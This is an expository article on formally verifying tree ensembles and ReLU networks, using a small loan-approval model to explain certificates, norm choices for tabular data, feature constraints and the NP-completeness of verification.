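# Formal verification of tree ensembles compared with neural networks

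## Tree ensembles, neural networks and what it means to verify them

Formally verifying a machine-learning model means trying to prove that it meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set, or to find an input that violates the requirement. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) point out in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that guidelines for avionics software already describe how design teams may use formal proofs for safety-critical programs. A trained model is harder to verify than an ordinary program because nobody wrote its rules down and a training algorithm set its parameters from data.

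A tree ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units. Both can make decisions from tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per feature, such as income or age. Tree ensembles are especially common for such data, and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) singles out finance as a sector that relies on them.

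Loan decisions show why someone would want a proof about a model. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues imagine a model that accepts or rejects loan applications and gets 99% of its test cases right. That figure does not show whether the model could accept an application from a man and reject the same application from a woman, or whether a change too small to notice could turn a rejection into an acceptance. Accuracy is an average over the test set, and both questions are about applications that may not be in it.

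### Decision trees, boxes and ensembles

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed threshold ("is income below 30?") and sends the input left or right. The path ends at a leaf, which stores the number that the tree outputs. A perfectly balanced tree of depth *d* has 2^*d* leaves.

Since every question concerns a single feature, the answers along a path confine each feature to an interval, possibly unbounded. Together, these intervals define the leaf's box. All inputs in the box reach the same leaf and get the same output. The boxes of one tree never overlap, and together they cover the whole input space. Some trees use questions about several features at once, which gives slanted boundaries, but the standard software libraries normally build trees with single-feature questions.

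A single tree tends to overfit, following its training data so closely that it does worse on new cases. The usual remedy is to combine many trees in an ensemble. In a random forest, each tree learns from a random part of the data, and the forest averages their outputs. Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and adds up their outputs. Boosted trees are typically shallow, with depths of 2 to 10, and boosting compensates by using many of them.

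After training, most of this difference stops mattering. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani observe that both models compute

F(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_M(x),

where T₁ to T_M are the trees, and that a random forest merely divides the result by M. To reach a yes or a no, the program compares the total with a threshold. Many boosting libraries first convert the total into a probability. The conversion has no effect on the analysis as long as a higher total always means a higher probability, which is the one condition that Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, place on it. A verifier, meaning a program that searches for the proof or the violation, can therefore work with the plain sum.

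### A loan model with three trees

The running example is the following ensemble, which is small enough to check by hand. Its two features are income, in thousands of euros, and debt, as a percentage of income. A positive total means approval.

- Tree 1 gives −2 if income is below 30, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives +1.5 if debt is below 40, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives +1 if income is 35 or more. Below 35, it gives −2 if debt is below 40 and +0.5 if debt is 40 or more.

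An applicant with income 36 and debt 38 collects +1, +1.5 and +1. The total is 3.5, and the bank approves the loan.

The trees have two, two and three leaves, so there are twelve ways to pick one leaf from each. Half of them are impossible. No applicant can get −1 from Tree 2 and −2 from Tree 3, for instance, because the first requires debt of at least 40 and the second requires debt below 40. A choice of leaves whose boxes do share at least one point is an output configuration, a term from Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*. The shared region is itself a box, and the ensemble's output is the same everywhere inside it. The loan model has six:

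| Income | Debt | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 30 | below 40 | −2 | +1.5 | −2 | −2.5 | reject |
| below 30 | 40 or more | −2 | −1 | +0.5 | −2.5 | reject |
| 30 to below 35 | below 40 | +1 | +1.5 | −2 | 0.5 | approve |
| 30 to below 35 | 40 or more | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | approve |
| 35 or more | below 40 | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | 3.5 | approve |
| 35 or more | 40 or more | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | approve |

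These six rows describe the model completely. They show that debt affects the score but never the decision, which is hard to see from the trees themselves. The model approves everyone with an income of 30 or more and rejects everyone else.

A table like this would make verification trivial, but it can be too large to build. The thresholds on each feature divide that feature's range into intervals, and together these intervals divide the input space into cells. Two income thresholds and one debt threshold make 3 × 2 = 6 cells, while twenty features with ten thresholds each would make 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰. Many neighboring cells may share an output configuration, but the number of configurations can still be far too large to list. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble.

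### A small ReLU network

In a neural network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. The most common choice in work on verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, treats it as an if-statement, and shows how a few of them can carry out familiar operations exactly. Three units are enough to return the larger of two numbers:

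max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y).

For x = 3 and y = 5 the three terms are 0, 5 and 0, and the answer is 5.

A network for the loan decision could have just two such units, one for income above 30 and one for debt above 40:

score = 0.5 × ReLU(income − 30) − 0.25 × ReLU(debt − 40) − 1.

The applicant with income 36 and debt 38 gets 0.5 × 6 − 0 − 1 = 2, which again means approval. This network also divides the input space into regions. There are four, determined by whether each unit is active (outputs a positive value) or outputs zero. But the score can vary within a region. When income is above 30, each additional thousand euros adds 0.5.

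A tree ensemble computes a piecewise constant function, whose value stays the same within each region of inputs and can jump at the boundaries between regions. When income rises from 29.99 to 30, for example, the total of the three trees jumps from −2.5 to 0.5. A ReLU network computes a function that is piecewise linear and continuous. Its graph consists of tilted planes that meet at their edges, so it can be very steep but cannot jump. Huybrechs notes that this restricts what such networks can compute, since an if-statement whose two branches disagree at the boundary has no exact ReLU version.

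A verifier has less work to do per region in a tree ensemble than in a neural network. An ensemble's output is constant over a region, so the verifier can evaluate it at any single point. A network's output is linear over a region, so the verifier has to find its lowest or highest value there, which is a small optimization problem and not hard either. The main difficulty in both cases is the number of regions, so an ensemble's constant outputs simplify each step but do not by themselves make the whole search short. A network with *n* ReLU units has up to 2^*n* patterns of active and inactive units, though many are impossible, just as half the leaf combinations of the loan model are.

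### Requirements, certificates and counterexamples

A requirement usually has the form "if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that set". *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) bases its survey of network verifiers on this pattern, which fits tree ensembles equally well. For example, a bank might require that no applicant with an income above 50 is rejected. The input set is then every possible applicant with such an income, including people who have never applied.

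Much of the research deals with local robustness, which requires the predicted class to stay the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given input. The motivation is adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) uses a definition in which the model classifies the original input correctly and the altered one differently, and every feature differs by less than a fixed limit. Other distance measures are possible, and the choice matters for tabular data because someone has to decide how many euros count as much as one percentage point of debt.

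Suppose for now that income and debt may each change by up to 5 in their own units. Our applicant, with income 36 and debt 38, can then have any income from 31 to 41 and any debt from 33 to 43. These ranges overlap only the last four rows of the table, whose totals are 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 1. All are positive, so the approval is safe. A proven result that no input in the stated set violates the requirement is called a certificate. If the permitted change grows to 7, the requirement fails, because an applicant with income 29 and debt 38 scores −2.5. That applicant is a counterexample, an input that violates the requirement, which anybody can confirm by running the model once. The dividing line is a change of 6, which lets income fall to 30 but no lower.

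The small network does worse on the same applicant. With a permitted change of 5, income can drop to 31, where the score is 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5, a rejection. This result doesn't generalize, since other weights would have reversed the comparison.

Local robustness requires predictions to be stable, not correct. If the model wrongly approves the applicant's loan at both 36 and 38, the certificate still holds. For this reason, some researchers build correctness into the definition. Calzavara and colleagues call a classifier robust on an input only if it predicts the true label for that input and for every altered version the attacker can produce.

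### How a proof differs from a test

The ordinary way to validate a model is to run it on many inputs and check the outputs. This takes little compute, and any violation it finds is just as conclusive as one found by a verifier, but it cannot certify that no violations exist. If one in a million of the applicants covered by the requirement violates it, ten thousand random trials will miss every violation about 99% of the time, and the bank's test report will show no problems in a model that breaks its requirement. Nor does rarity under random sampling protect against someone who searches for violations deliberately, as a fraudster would. Cazzaro (2024), in *Efficient and Principled Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, notes that a verifier gives a formal guarantee but raises the questions of whether it is sound, whether it is complete and whether it can handle large models.

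A verifier is sound if it never reports a requirement as proved when the requirement is false. It is complete if it always reaches a correct yes or no, given enough time and memory. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that tries a thousand random inputs and reports "proved" when none fails is unsound.

A verifier can also be useful if it is sound but incomplete. For the earlier applicant at 36 and 38, with changes of up to 5, a crude but fast method takes the worst leaf within reach in each tree separately and adds up the results: +1, −1 and −2, for a total of −2. The true total can never be lower than this sum, so a positive sum would prove the approval safe. Here the sum is negative because it combines two leaves that no applicant can reach together, so the method must return "unknown" even though the approval is safe. Liu and colleagues describe the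 same trade-off for networks, where many algorithms overestimate the range of possible outputs to save time.

Soundness is the one of the two properties that a high-stakes user cannot give up, and the neural network community scores its tools accordingly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which each task consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

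### Who builds verifiers for trees

The results of that contest list thirteen tools, from universities in the United States, Europe, Australia and India, among other places. Fewer researchers work on trees, and a handful of groups did most of the work discussed in later sections.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) gave an early exact method for finding the smallest change to an input that flips an ensemble's prediction. In tests on handwritten digits, tree ensembles were as accurate as the competing models, including a three-layer neural network, but were consistently the easiest to fool. Ease of analysis therefore doesn't imply robustness, and a verifier may well prove that a model is fragile.

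Laurens Devos, Wannes Meert and Jesse Davis at KU Leuven in Belgium developed Veritas, a search-based verifier that handles many kinds of requirement. Devos, Lorenzo Cascioli and Davis extended it to models with more than two classes. Researchers at Saarland University have since worked with the Leuven group to apply Veritas to tree ensembles that choose actions step by step (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*). The Leuven researchers also work on making the models smaller, both because complex ensembles are hard to verify and because they want to run models on small devices (Devos, Martens and colleagues, 2025, *Compressing Tree Ensembles through Level-wise Optimization and Pruning*).

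John Törnblom, of the aerospace company Saab, and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani, of Linköping University, wrote the verifier VoTE with safety-critical systems in mind. Stefano Calzavara, Lorenzo Cazzaro, Claudio Lucchese and their coauthors at Ca' Foscari University design learning algorithms that produce ensembles that are easy to verify. S. Akshay, Ashutosh Gupta and their group at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay study sensitivity, meaning whether two inputs that differ only in chosen features, such as sex or age, can receive different predictions. The group's most recent paper, by Naik and colleagues at the 2026 Computer-Aided Verification conference, goes beyond finding one such pair and estimates how many regions of the input space are affected.

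## Writing the requirement: what counts as a small change in tabular data

Before a verifier can prove that small changes don't affect a decision, someone has to define "small". The loan example let income and debt each change by up to 5 in their own units, but there is no reason in lending to treat 5,000 euros of income as equivalent to five percentage points of debt. A verifier takes the set of inputs as given, so a correct proof can cover changes that never happen or omit changes that do.

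### Norms and norm balls

Most research on robustness measures a change with a norm, which turns the changes in all features into a single number. The norm ball of a given radius around an applicant contains every row within that distance. Four norms are common, and Kantchelian and colleagues tested models under all of them. If income changes by *a* and debt by *b*, they work as follows:

- L-infinity is the largest single change, max(|a|, |b|). With a radius of 5, every feature in the row may move by 5 at the same time.
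- L1 is the sum of the changes, |a| + |b|. The features share the radius, so income could move by 3 and debt by 2.
- L2 is the straight-line distance, √(a² + b²). A radius of 5 allows changes of 3 and 4 together, since 9 + 16 = 25.
- L0 is the number of features that change at all. With a radius of 1, one feature may take any value and the rest stay fixed.

The differences between norms grow with the number of features. In a row with 100 features, an L-infinity radius of 5 allows changes that add up to as much as 500, while an L1 radius of 5 allows a total of at most 5.

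For the applicant with income 36 and debt 38, these are the smallest changes that lead to a rejection:

| Norm | Three-tree ensemble | Small ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | just over 6 | 3.33 |
| L1 | just over 6 | 4 |
| L2 | just over 6 | 4 |
| L0 | 1 | 1 |

The ensemble's decision depends on income alone, so the smallest change that alters it has the same size under L-infinity, L1 and L2. In the network, a lower income and a higher debt both reduce the score. Lowering income and raising debt by 3.33 each brings the score to zero. This change has size 3.33 under L-infinity, which measures only the largest change to any feature, and 6.67 under L1, which adds the changes together. Lowering income alone by 4 also brings the score to zero, and is a smaller change under L1.

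A model can be robust under one norm and fragile under another. Kantchelian and colleagues retrained a boosted ensemble on more than 11 million altered images of digits, each with at most 28 of its 784 pixels changed. The new model was the hardest in their comparison to fool under L0, but it was easier to fool than the original ensemble under the other three norms.

Verifiers for trees mostly use the L-infinity norm to measure the size of a change. Its ball is a box, so the program can check whether any input in the box can reach a given leaf by comparing intervals one feature at a time. This simplifies the computation, but it doesn't show that L-infinity describes the changes that occur in loan files.

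### From images to loan files

Norm balls became popular through research on images. Every feature of an image is a pixel value on the same scale, and a small enough ball contains only images that look alike to a viewer. These images should all have the same label, so a classifier whose output changes within the ball misclassifies at least one of them.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that imperceptibility is a poor test of what counts as a small change in tabular data. Their example is a fraud detector that receives the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and even less clear whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is. Imperceptibility may also be irrelevant, because a fraudster who can get $2,000 past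 the detector has no reason to stop at $201.

The features in a loan file have different units, and the applicant cannot change some of them. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) treats 19 features of a credit dataset as fixed because the lender controls them. Some features, such as age, move in only one direction, and others move more easily one way than the other. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware, where removing a digital signature is easier than adding one from Microsoft. Some features also depend on others. For example, debt as a percentage of income changes whenever income does.

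*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that 13 of 19 gradient-based attacks on tabular data adapt methods designed for images. The review suggests that small adjustments to these methods might be enough in many situations, although categories and complex dependencies often need specialized methods. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows that a standard gradient attack without such adjustments can turn census records into rows outside the data distribution. This problem is worse for checks over all possible inputs, because they set no distance limit.

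### How rescaling changes the radius

In original units, the ensemble's certified radius for our applicant, meaning the distance within which the prediction provably stays the same, is 6.

Data preparation often rescales each feature to between 0 and 1 by subtracting the smallest value in the training data and dividing by the range. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 200 and debts from 0 to 100. The applicant's income becomes 36/200 = 0.18, the threshold of 30 becomes 0.15, and the certified radius is 0.03. If someone with an income of 2,000 then enters the training data, and the trees change only in scale, the applicant's income becomes 0.018, the threshold 0.015 and the certified radius 0.003.

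| Scale | Certified radius | Income change covered | Debt change covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 6 | 6,000 euros | 6 points |
| Incomes range over 200 | 0.03 | 6,000 euros | 3 points |
| Incomes range over 2,000 | 0.003 | 6,000 euros | 0.3 points |

One outlier has cut the radius to a tenth, even though the model gives every applicant the same decision as before. The ball has also changed shape, since it still covers 6,000 euros of income but now only 0.3 points of debt share instead of 6. This change in shape is harmless here only because debt never affects the ensemble's decision.

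A fixed radius causes the opposite problem. If the bank checks every model at 0.03, the applicant passes before the outlier enters the data and fails afterwards, because 0.03 now stands for 60,000 euros. For the same reason, certified radii from two papers or two models are comparable only if the scaling is the same.

Dividing by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles would make the number steadier, since a single outlier barely changes that distance. But any such statistic measures how much applicants differ from one another, not how far one applicant's stated income could be from the truth. The training data may not contain that information.

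### Categories and whole numbers

Suppose the bank adds employment status, with the values employed, self-employed and unemployed. One-hot encoding, the usual way to turn such a feature into numbers, gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. An employed applicant becomes (1, 0, 0), and a tree tests for a status by comparing the value in that status's column with 0.5.

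An L-infinity ball fits one-hot encoding badly at any radius. Below 0.5, no column can cross the split at 0.5, so employment status cannot change. A certificate for a radius of 0.03 therefore covers no change of category. Above 0.5, every column can cross independently. Three columns then allow 2³ = 8 patterns, of which only 3 are real categories, and ten columns allow 1,024 patterns, of which only 10 are. The other patterns represent people with several employment statuses or none. If incomes span 200,000 euros and are scaled to [0, 1], the same radius also lets income move by more than 100,000 euros, so no single radius allows employment status to change while keeping the change in income small.

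Impossible rows lead to false alarms. For example, an ensemble might have three trees, each of which adds 1 if its own employment column is 1 and 0 otherwise, and approve a loan when the total is above 0.5. Every real applicant has a 1 in exactly one of these columns, so they all score 1 and get the loan. But a verifier that searches the whole ball will find the row (0, 0, 0), which scores 0, and report it as a counterexample.

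Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, encountered this problem with Silva, a verifier for trees. Silva is sound and complete for L-infinity balls over numerical features, but it loses completeness when features are one-hot encoded. They fix this by requiring each column to be 0 or 1 and the columns of one feature to sum to 1. Kantchelian and colleagues write the same restriction as one equation in their integer program, and Veritas can enforce it during its search.

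Features with whole-number values need a similar condition. If the bank records income in whole thousands, a radius of 6.5 is safe for our applicant, because the nearest income that leads to rejection is 29, a change of 7. Without the integer condition, the verifier would report an income of 29.5 as a counterexample.

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured how much such conditions matter in testing. Their tool, AURORA, attacks a model in several ways and flags three kinds of invalid one-hot row: those with values other than 0 and 1, those with several active categories, and those with none. They tried it on a boosted ensemble that detects network intrusions with 99.74% accuracy from two numerical and two categorical features. An attack designed for images changed the prediction for 81.8% of 1,000 test rows, but some of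 its rows held values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain 0 or 1. When the tool discounted implausible rows, the rate fell to 0.12%. A version of the attack that rounded whole-number features and kept one category active changed 42.9% of the predictions, with no discount.

On AURORA's scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most robust, the ensemble's worst-case score was 73 against attacks that ignored the conditions and 13 against attacks that respected them. Ignoring validity can thus make a model look safer in a test, because the attack produces invalid rows, which the tool then discounts. In a proof, including impossible rows can instead stop the verifier from certifying a safe model, but any certificate it does issue still holds for the real rows.

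The timing of the repair also matters. Silva and colleagues round the rows after the attack has finished, and some of the repaired rows no longer receive the prediction the attacker wanted. A verifier has to apply the conditions during the search, because even if rounding a counterexample restores the original decision, another valid row may still violate the requirement.

### Limits and prices

The simplest improvement on a single radius is a separate limit for each feature and direction. The bank could allow stated income to be up to 5 too high but only 1 too low, and hold age fixed. The allowed inputs still form a box, so a tree verifier can handle them as easily as an L-infinity ball.

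Chen and colleagues build such limits into training. They rate how expensive each feature is for an attacker to raise and to lower, and allow larger changes where the expense is lower. In their example with four data points, one split gets 75% of them right under an L-infinity attack, but only 50% against an attacker who finds one direction easier than the others. A split chosen with the realistic limits gets all four right against that same attacker. In a case study on Twitter spam, evading their best model cost 10.6 times as much as evading a model trained in the ordinary way. Wider limits generally reduced accuracy and did not always add robustness.

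Separate limits have a weakness, which is that an attacker can use all of them at once. Kireev and colleagues therefore give each change a price and limit the total:

cost(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x₁′) + c₂(x₂, x₂′) + … ≤ budget.

Raising a feature can cost more than lowering it, and switching category can have a cost too. A switch changes two one-hot columns, so the L1 distance is halved for training to avoid counting the switch twice.

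Suppose that misstating income costs an applicant 200 euros per thousand and hiding debt costs 100 euros per percentage point. With a budget of 1,000 euros, the applicant can change income by 5 thousand, debt by 10 points, or income by 3 thousand and debt by 4 points. These possible changes do not form a box, but a verifier that accepts only boxes can use the smallest box around them, which allows changes of 5 thousand and 10 points together. The result is sound, but it may include a false alarm about a change that would cost 2,000 euros.

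Attackers also differ in what they stand to gain. Kireev and colleagues define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some margin. If approval is worth 1,000 euros, a rejected applicant with an income of 28 can get it by spending 400, for a profit of 600. At an income of 24, the necessary lie costs 1,200, so the attack doesn't pay. If each applicant's gain is fixed, this amounts to giving each one a different budget.

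They tested the idea on about 3,400 Twitter accounts, 600,000 financial transactions and 300,000 home loan applicants. One of their baselines removes every feature that the attacker can alter. This lowers accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3% for detecting Twitter bots, so a designer could drop those features. For home loans, where the attacker can alter 28 of the 33 features, accuracy falls from 68.0% to 55.6%, close to the 50.1% from random guessing. On the loan data, training against a fixed budget gave little protection against attackers who seek profit, and one setting even increased their profit. Training against profit-seeking attackers worked better, and at a loose setting it reduced successful attacks by 40% without lowering accuracy.

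These experiments use heuristic search, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, and the researchers chose features that they could treat as independent. Setting the prices is the harder problem in practice, since a bank doesn't know what a forged payslip costs. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound on the cost is enough, because a model that is robust at that cost is still robust if forgery costs more.

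### Attackers written as programs

Some manipulations depend on the current value of a feature or take several steps. In *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020) describe the attacker by rules instead of a distance, which they consider inappropriate for tasks like loan assignment. Each rule names a feature, the interval in which the rule applies, the amount it may add and its cost. The attacker can apply rules repeatedly and in any order, as long as their total cost stays within the attacker's budget.

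A rule for the loan model might let an attacker add up to 1 to an income between 20 and 40. Each use takes 5 from the attacker's budget of 10, so the attacker can use the rule twice. An applicant with an income of 28 can then reach 30 and get the loan, but one with 27 can reach only 29.

The tool TreeCert turns the decision tree into a series of if-statements and the attacker into a loop that repeatedly chooses rules. It then analyzes the combined program without running it. It uses the attacker's budget to work out how often each rule can fire, how far each feature can therefore move, and which leaves are within reach as a result. The computed ranges can be too wide but never too narrow, so the analysis is sound but can raise false alarms.

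In the experiment on census data, four rules set what an attacker could change. Raising capital gains by 200 or lowering capital losses by 200 used 5 units of the attacker's budget, and adding an hour of work or a year of age used 10. The tree's error rate was 14% without an attacker and 20% with a budget of 80, for which TreeCert gave an upper bound of 21%. Across all three datasets, the bound was never more than two percentage points too high. An exact method that lists representative attacks took about three times as long with each step up in the budget and more than 12 hours at a budget of 100, whereas TreeCert always finished within an hour. TreeCert handles only single trees. Calzavara and colleagues describe extending it to ensembles as an engineering matter and leave the precision and speed of that extension for later work.

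### Features that depend on one another

The loan model's box ignores the fact that debt as a percentage of income depends on income. An applicant with an income of 36 thousand euros and debt at 38% of it owes 13,680 euros. If income falls to 31 thousand and the debt in euros stays the same, the percentage rises to 44.1. The box from the earlier check allows changes of up to 5, so it stops at 43% and leaves out this case, which is common among borrowers.

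This matters for the small network but not for the ensemble. A verifier can correctly certify the network's approval for changes of up to 3.3 in both features. Yet a fall in income of 3.2, with no new borrowing, leads to a rejection because it raises the debt percentage by 3.7 points. The solution is to let income vary, compute the percentage from it, and verify a box that contains all the resulting pairs. Several small boxes along the curve fit it more closely than one large box and cause fewer false alarms.

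Real datasets contain many such relationships. TabularBench includes five datasets, with between 7 and 360 constraints each. In its data on phishing links, the host name cannot be longer than the whole address. In its network traffic data, an attacker can add connections but not remove them. Simonetto and colleagues attacked more than 200 neural networks by combining gradient steps with search, using an L2 radius of 0.5 by default. They counted any row that broke a constraint as a failed attack. On the credit data, five network designs with ordinary training classified 66% to 70% of the attacked class correctly before the attack. Under attack, accuracy fell below 8% for four of them and to 54% for the fifth.

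Simonetto and colleagues found no relation, under ordinary training, between a network's robustness to attacks that ignore the constraints and its robustness to attacks that respect them. A bank that picked its model by the easier test, which ignores the constraints, could end up with one of the models weakest against attacks that respect them. The benchmark uses L2 distance because it is well established, but does not settle which distance to use. Simonetto and colleagues note that nobody has compared the proposed measures of imperceptibility with each other or with human judgment.

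Writing constraints by hand is laborious, so some tools extract them from data. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes one such tool, CaFA, which attacks neural networks and looks for combinations of values that should not occur together. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) explains that CaFA alters a row, checks it against these constraints with a logic solver, and adjusts the row if it breaks any.

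Rules mined from training data are riskier in a proof than in an attack. Suppose the mined rule is that no applicant under 21 earns more than 80,000 euros, because none in the training data does. An attack that follows this rule only misses some adversarial examples, but a proof that assumes it gives no guarantee for a 20-year-old who earns more and applies later.

### Choosing and documenting the set

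Ranzato and colleagues state that a guarantee for one set also holds for every subset of it, and this principle helps most with uncertain cases. It is safer to include an uncertain change than to leave it out, and to remove rows only when they are impossible by definition. The following procedure applies this principle to a model that a bank or hospital is about to verify.

1. Write down what causes the change. Typing errors, deliberate lies and real changes in a person's situation call for different sets. An applicant who really earns more should be able to get a different decision.
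2. List every feature with its unit, its type and its possible values. Note whether it can change, in which direction, and which other features change with it.
3. Set limits in original units and give a reason for each, such as the size of the errors that auditors find in stated incomes. Convert them to the model's scale only afterwards, and keep the scaling constants with the result.
4. Add the conditions for whole numbers and categories, and compute derived features from their sources. Keep rules that hold by definition apart from patterns found in data, and use only the former to shrink the set.
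5. If changes cost money or effort, add a total budget, with prices at the low end of what is plausible.
6. Try the set out before relying on it. Pairs of real records, such as an application before and after a correction, should fall inside it. If the verifier returns an impossible row, add the missing condition and run it again.
7. Report results for several sizes. Simonetto and colleagues found that one network for detecting phishing links, after training against attacks, dropped from 92% accuracy under attack to 0% when they raised the L2 radius from 0.5 to 5.
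8. Repeat the check whenever the model, the encoding or the scaling changes.

For the loan model, the entry for our applicant could read: "Error in stated income of up to 5,000 euros either way; debt fixed at 13,680 euros; percentage recomputed." As income rises from 31,000 to 41,000 euros, debt falls from 44.1% to 33.4% of income. The ensemble approves every row in this set, but the network rejects the applicant at the lower end of the income range.

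## How hard the problem is in the worst case

Once the requirement is written down, a verifier has to search the set of inputs it describes. This search can be quick for a single decision tree. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani mention an experiment in which other researchers trained a neural network to play the video game Pong, extracted a decision tree from it, and proved properties of the tree within seconds. The result seems to confirm the common assumption that the search is easy for trees and hard for neural networks, but it does not carry over to ensembles of trees.

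### Checking a single tree

A verifier can check a single tree by looking at every leaf. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the procedure for the L-infinity norm. The procedure starts with a box that covers the whole input space and cuts it in two at each question, so one walk through the tree produces every leaf's box. For each leaf that would change the decision, it then measures how far the input must move to enter the box. A feature already inside the box's interval needs no change, and any other feature must move to the nearest end of the interval. The largest of these moves is the distance to that leaf, and the smallest distance to any such leaf is exactly how far the input must move to change the decision.

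Suppose Tree 3 of the loan model decided alone. Our applicant, with income 36 and debt 38, gets +1. Only one leaf leads to a rejection, and its box contains incomes below 35 and debts below 40. The applicant's debt is already in that range, and income has to fall by just over 1 to enter the box, so the certified radius is 1.

The running time is proportional to the number of leaves, so even a tree of depth 20, with about a million leaves, takes little computation. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the procedure also works for the other norms, because the nearest point of a box is the same under all of them and only the final distance calculation changes.

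### Counting combinations of leaves

An ensemble's decision depends on one leaf from every tree. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) says that XGBoost, a popular boosting program, performs remarkably well with about 100 trees of depth 5 or 6. A full tree of depth 6 has 64 leaves, so 100 such trees allow 64¹⁰⁰ = 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

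Nearly all of these combinations are impossible because their boxes do not overlap. The 100 trees contain 6,300 splits in total. If these are spread evenly over 20 features, each feature has 315 thresholds and 316 intervals, giving 316²⁰, or about 10⁵⁰, cells. Every output configuration fills at least one cell, so there are at most 10⁵⁰ configurations. Fewer than one combination in 10¹³⁰ can therefore occur, but that still leaves far too many to list.

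With only two features, the same 6,300 questions make about ten million cells, which a laptop can check one by one. Chen and colleagues generalize this observation into a bound. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, exact verification takes on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d steps, whichever is smaller. The problem is therefore manageable when either the number of trees or the number of features is small.

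A ReLU network with one hidden layer is also easier to verify when it has few features. With two features, each unit divides the plane along a line, and 50 lines create at most 1,276 regions, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ conceivable patterns of active and inactive units.

### What NP-complete means

Some problems, such as a Sudoku, can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). The class NP consists of the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The class P consists of the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer from scratch in polynomial time.

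A verifier determines whether a counterexample exists. If one does, the counterexample itself is the evidence. Nobody knows of an equally short kind of evidence that works in every case where no counterexample exists. A bank can therefore confirm a reported violation at once, but confirming a certificate that there are no violations may take as much work as producing it did.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, including coloring a map with three colors, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains that either all of them have a polynomial-time method or none does. The P versus NP problem is whether such a method exists, and MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists it as open. Most computer scientists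 believe none exists, and Basu and Sabin add that even a proof that one does might not provide a method fast enough to use.

### The same puzzle inside trees and networks

Verification is NP-hard if a verifier could be used to solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. For both tree ensembles and ReLU networks, researchers used 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a set of clauses, such as "a or not b or c", can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

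Kantchelian and colleagues build one tree per clause. Each tree tests the clause's three variables in turn, and exactly one path corresponds to the clause being false. In a puzzle with 13 clauses, that path's leaf outputs −13 and every other leaf outputs +1. If all the clauses are true, the total is 13. If any clause is false, the total is at most 12 − 13 = −1. So the ensemble gives a positive output for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether an ensemble can ever give a positive output is therefore NP-complete, even when the question involves no distance or norm.

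Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, do the same with a ReLU network. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single unit computes a clause:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)).

Each clause has the value 1 if at least one of its three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values, and the verification question is whether the sum can equal the number of clauses.

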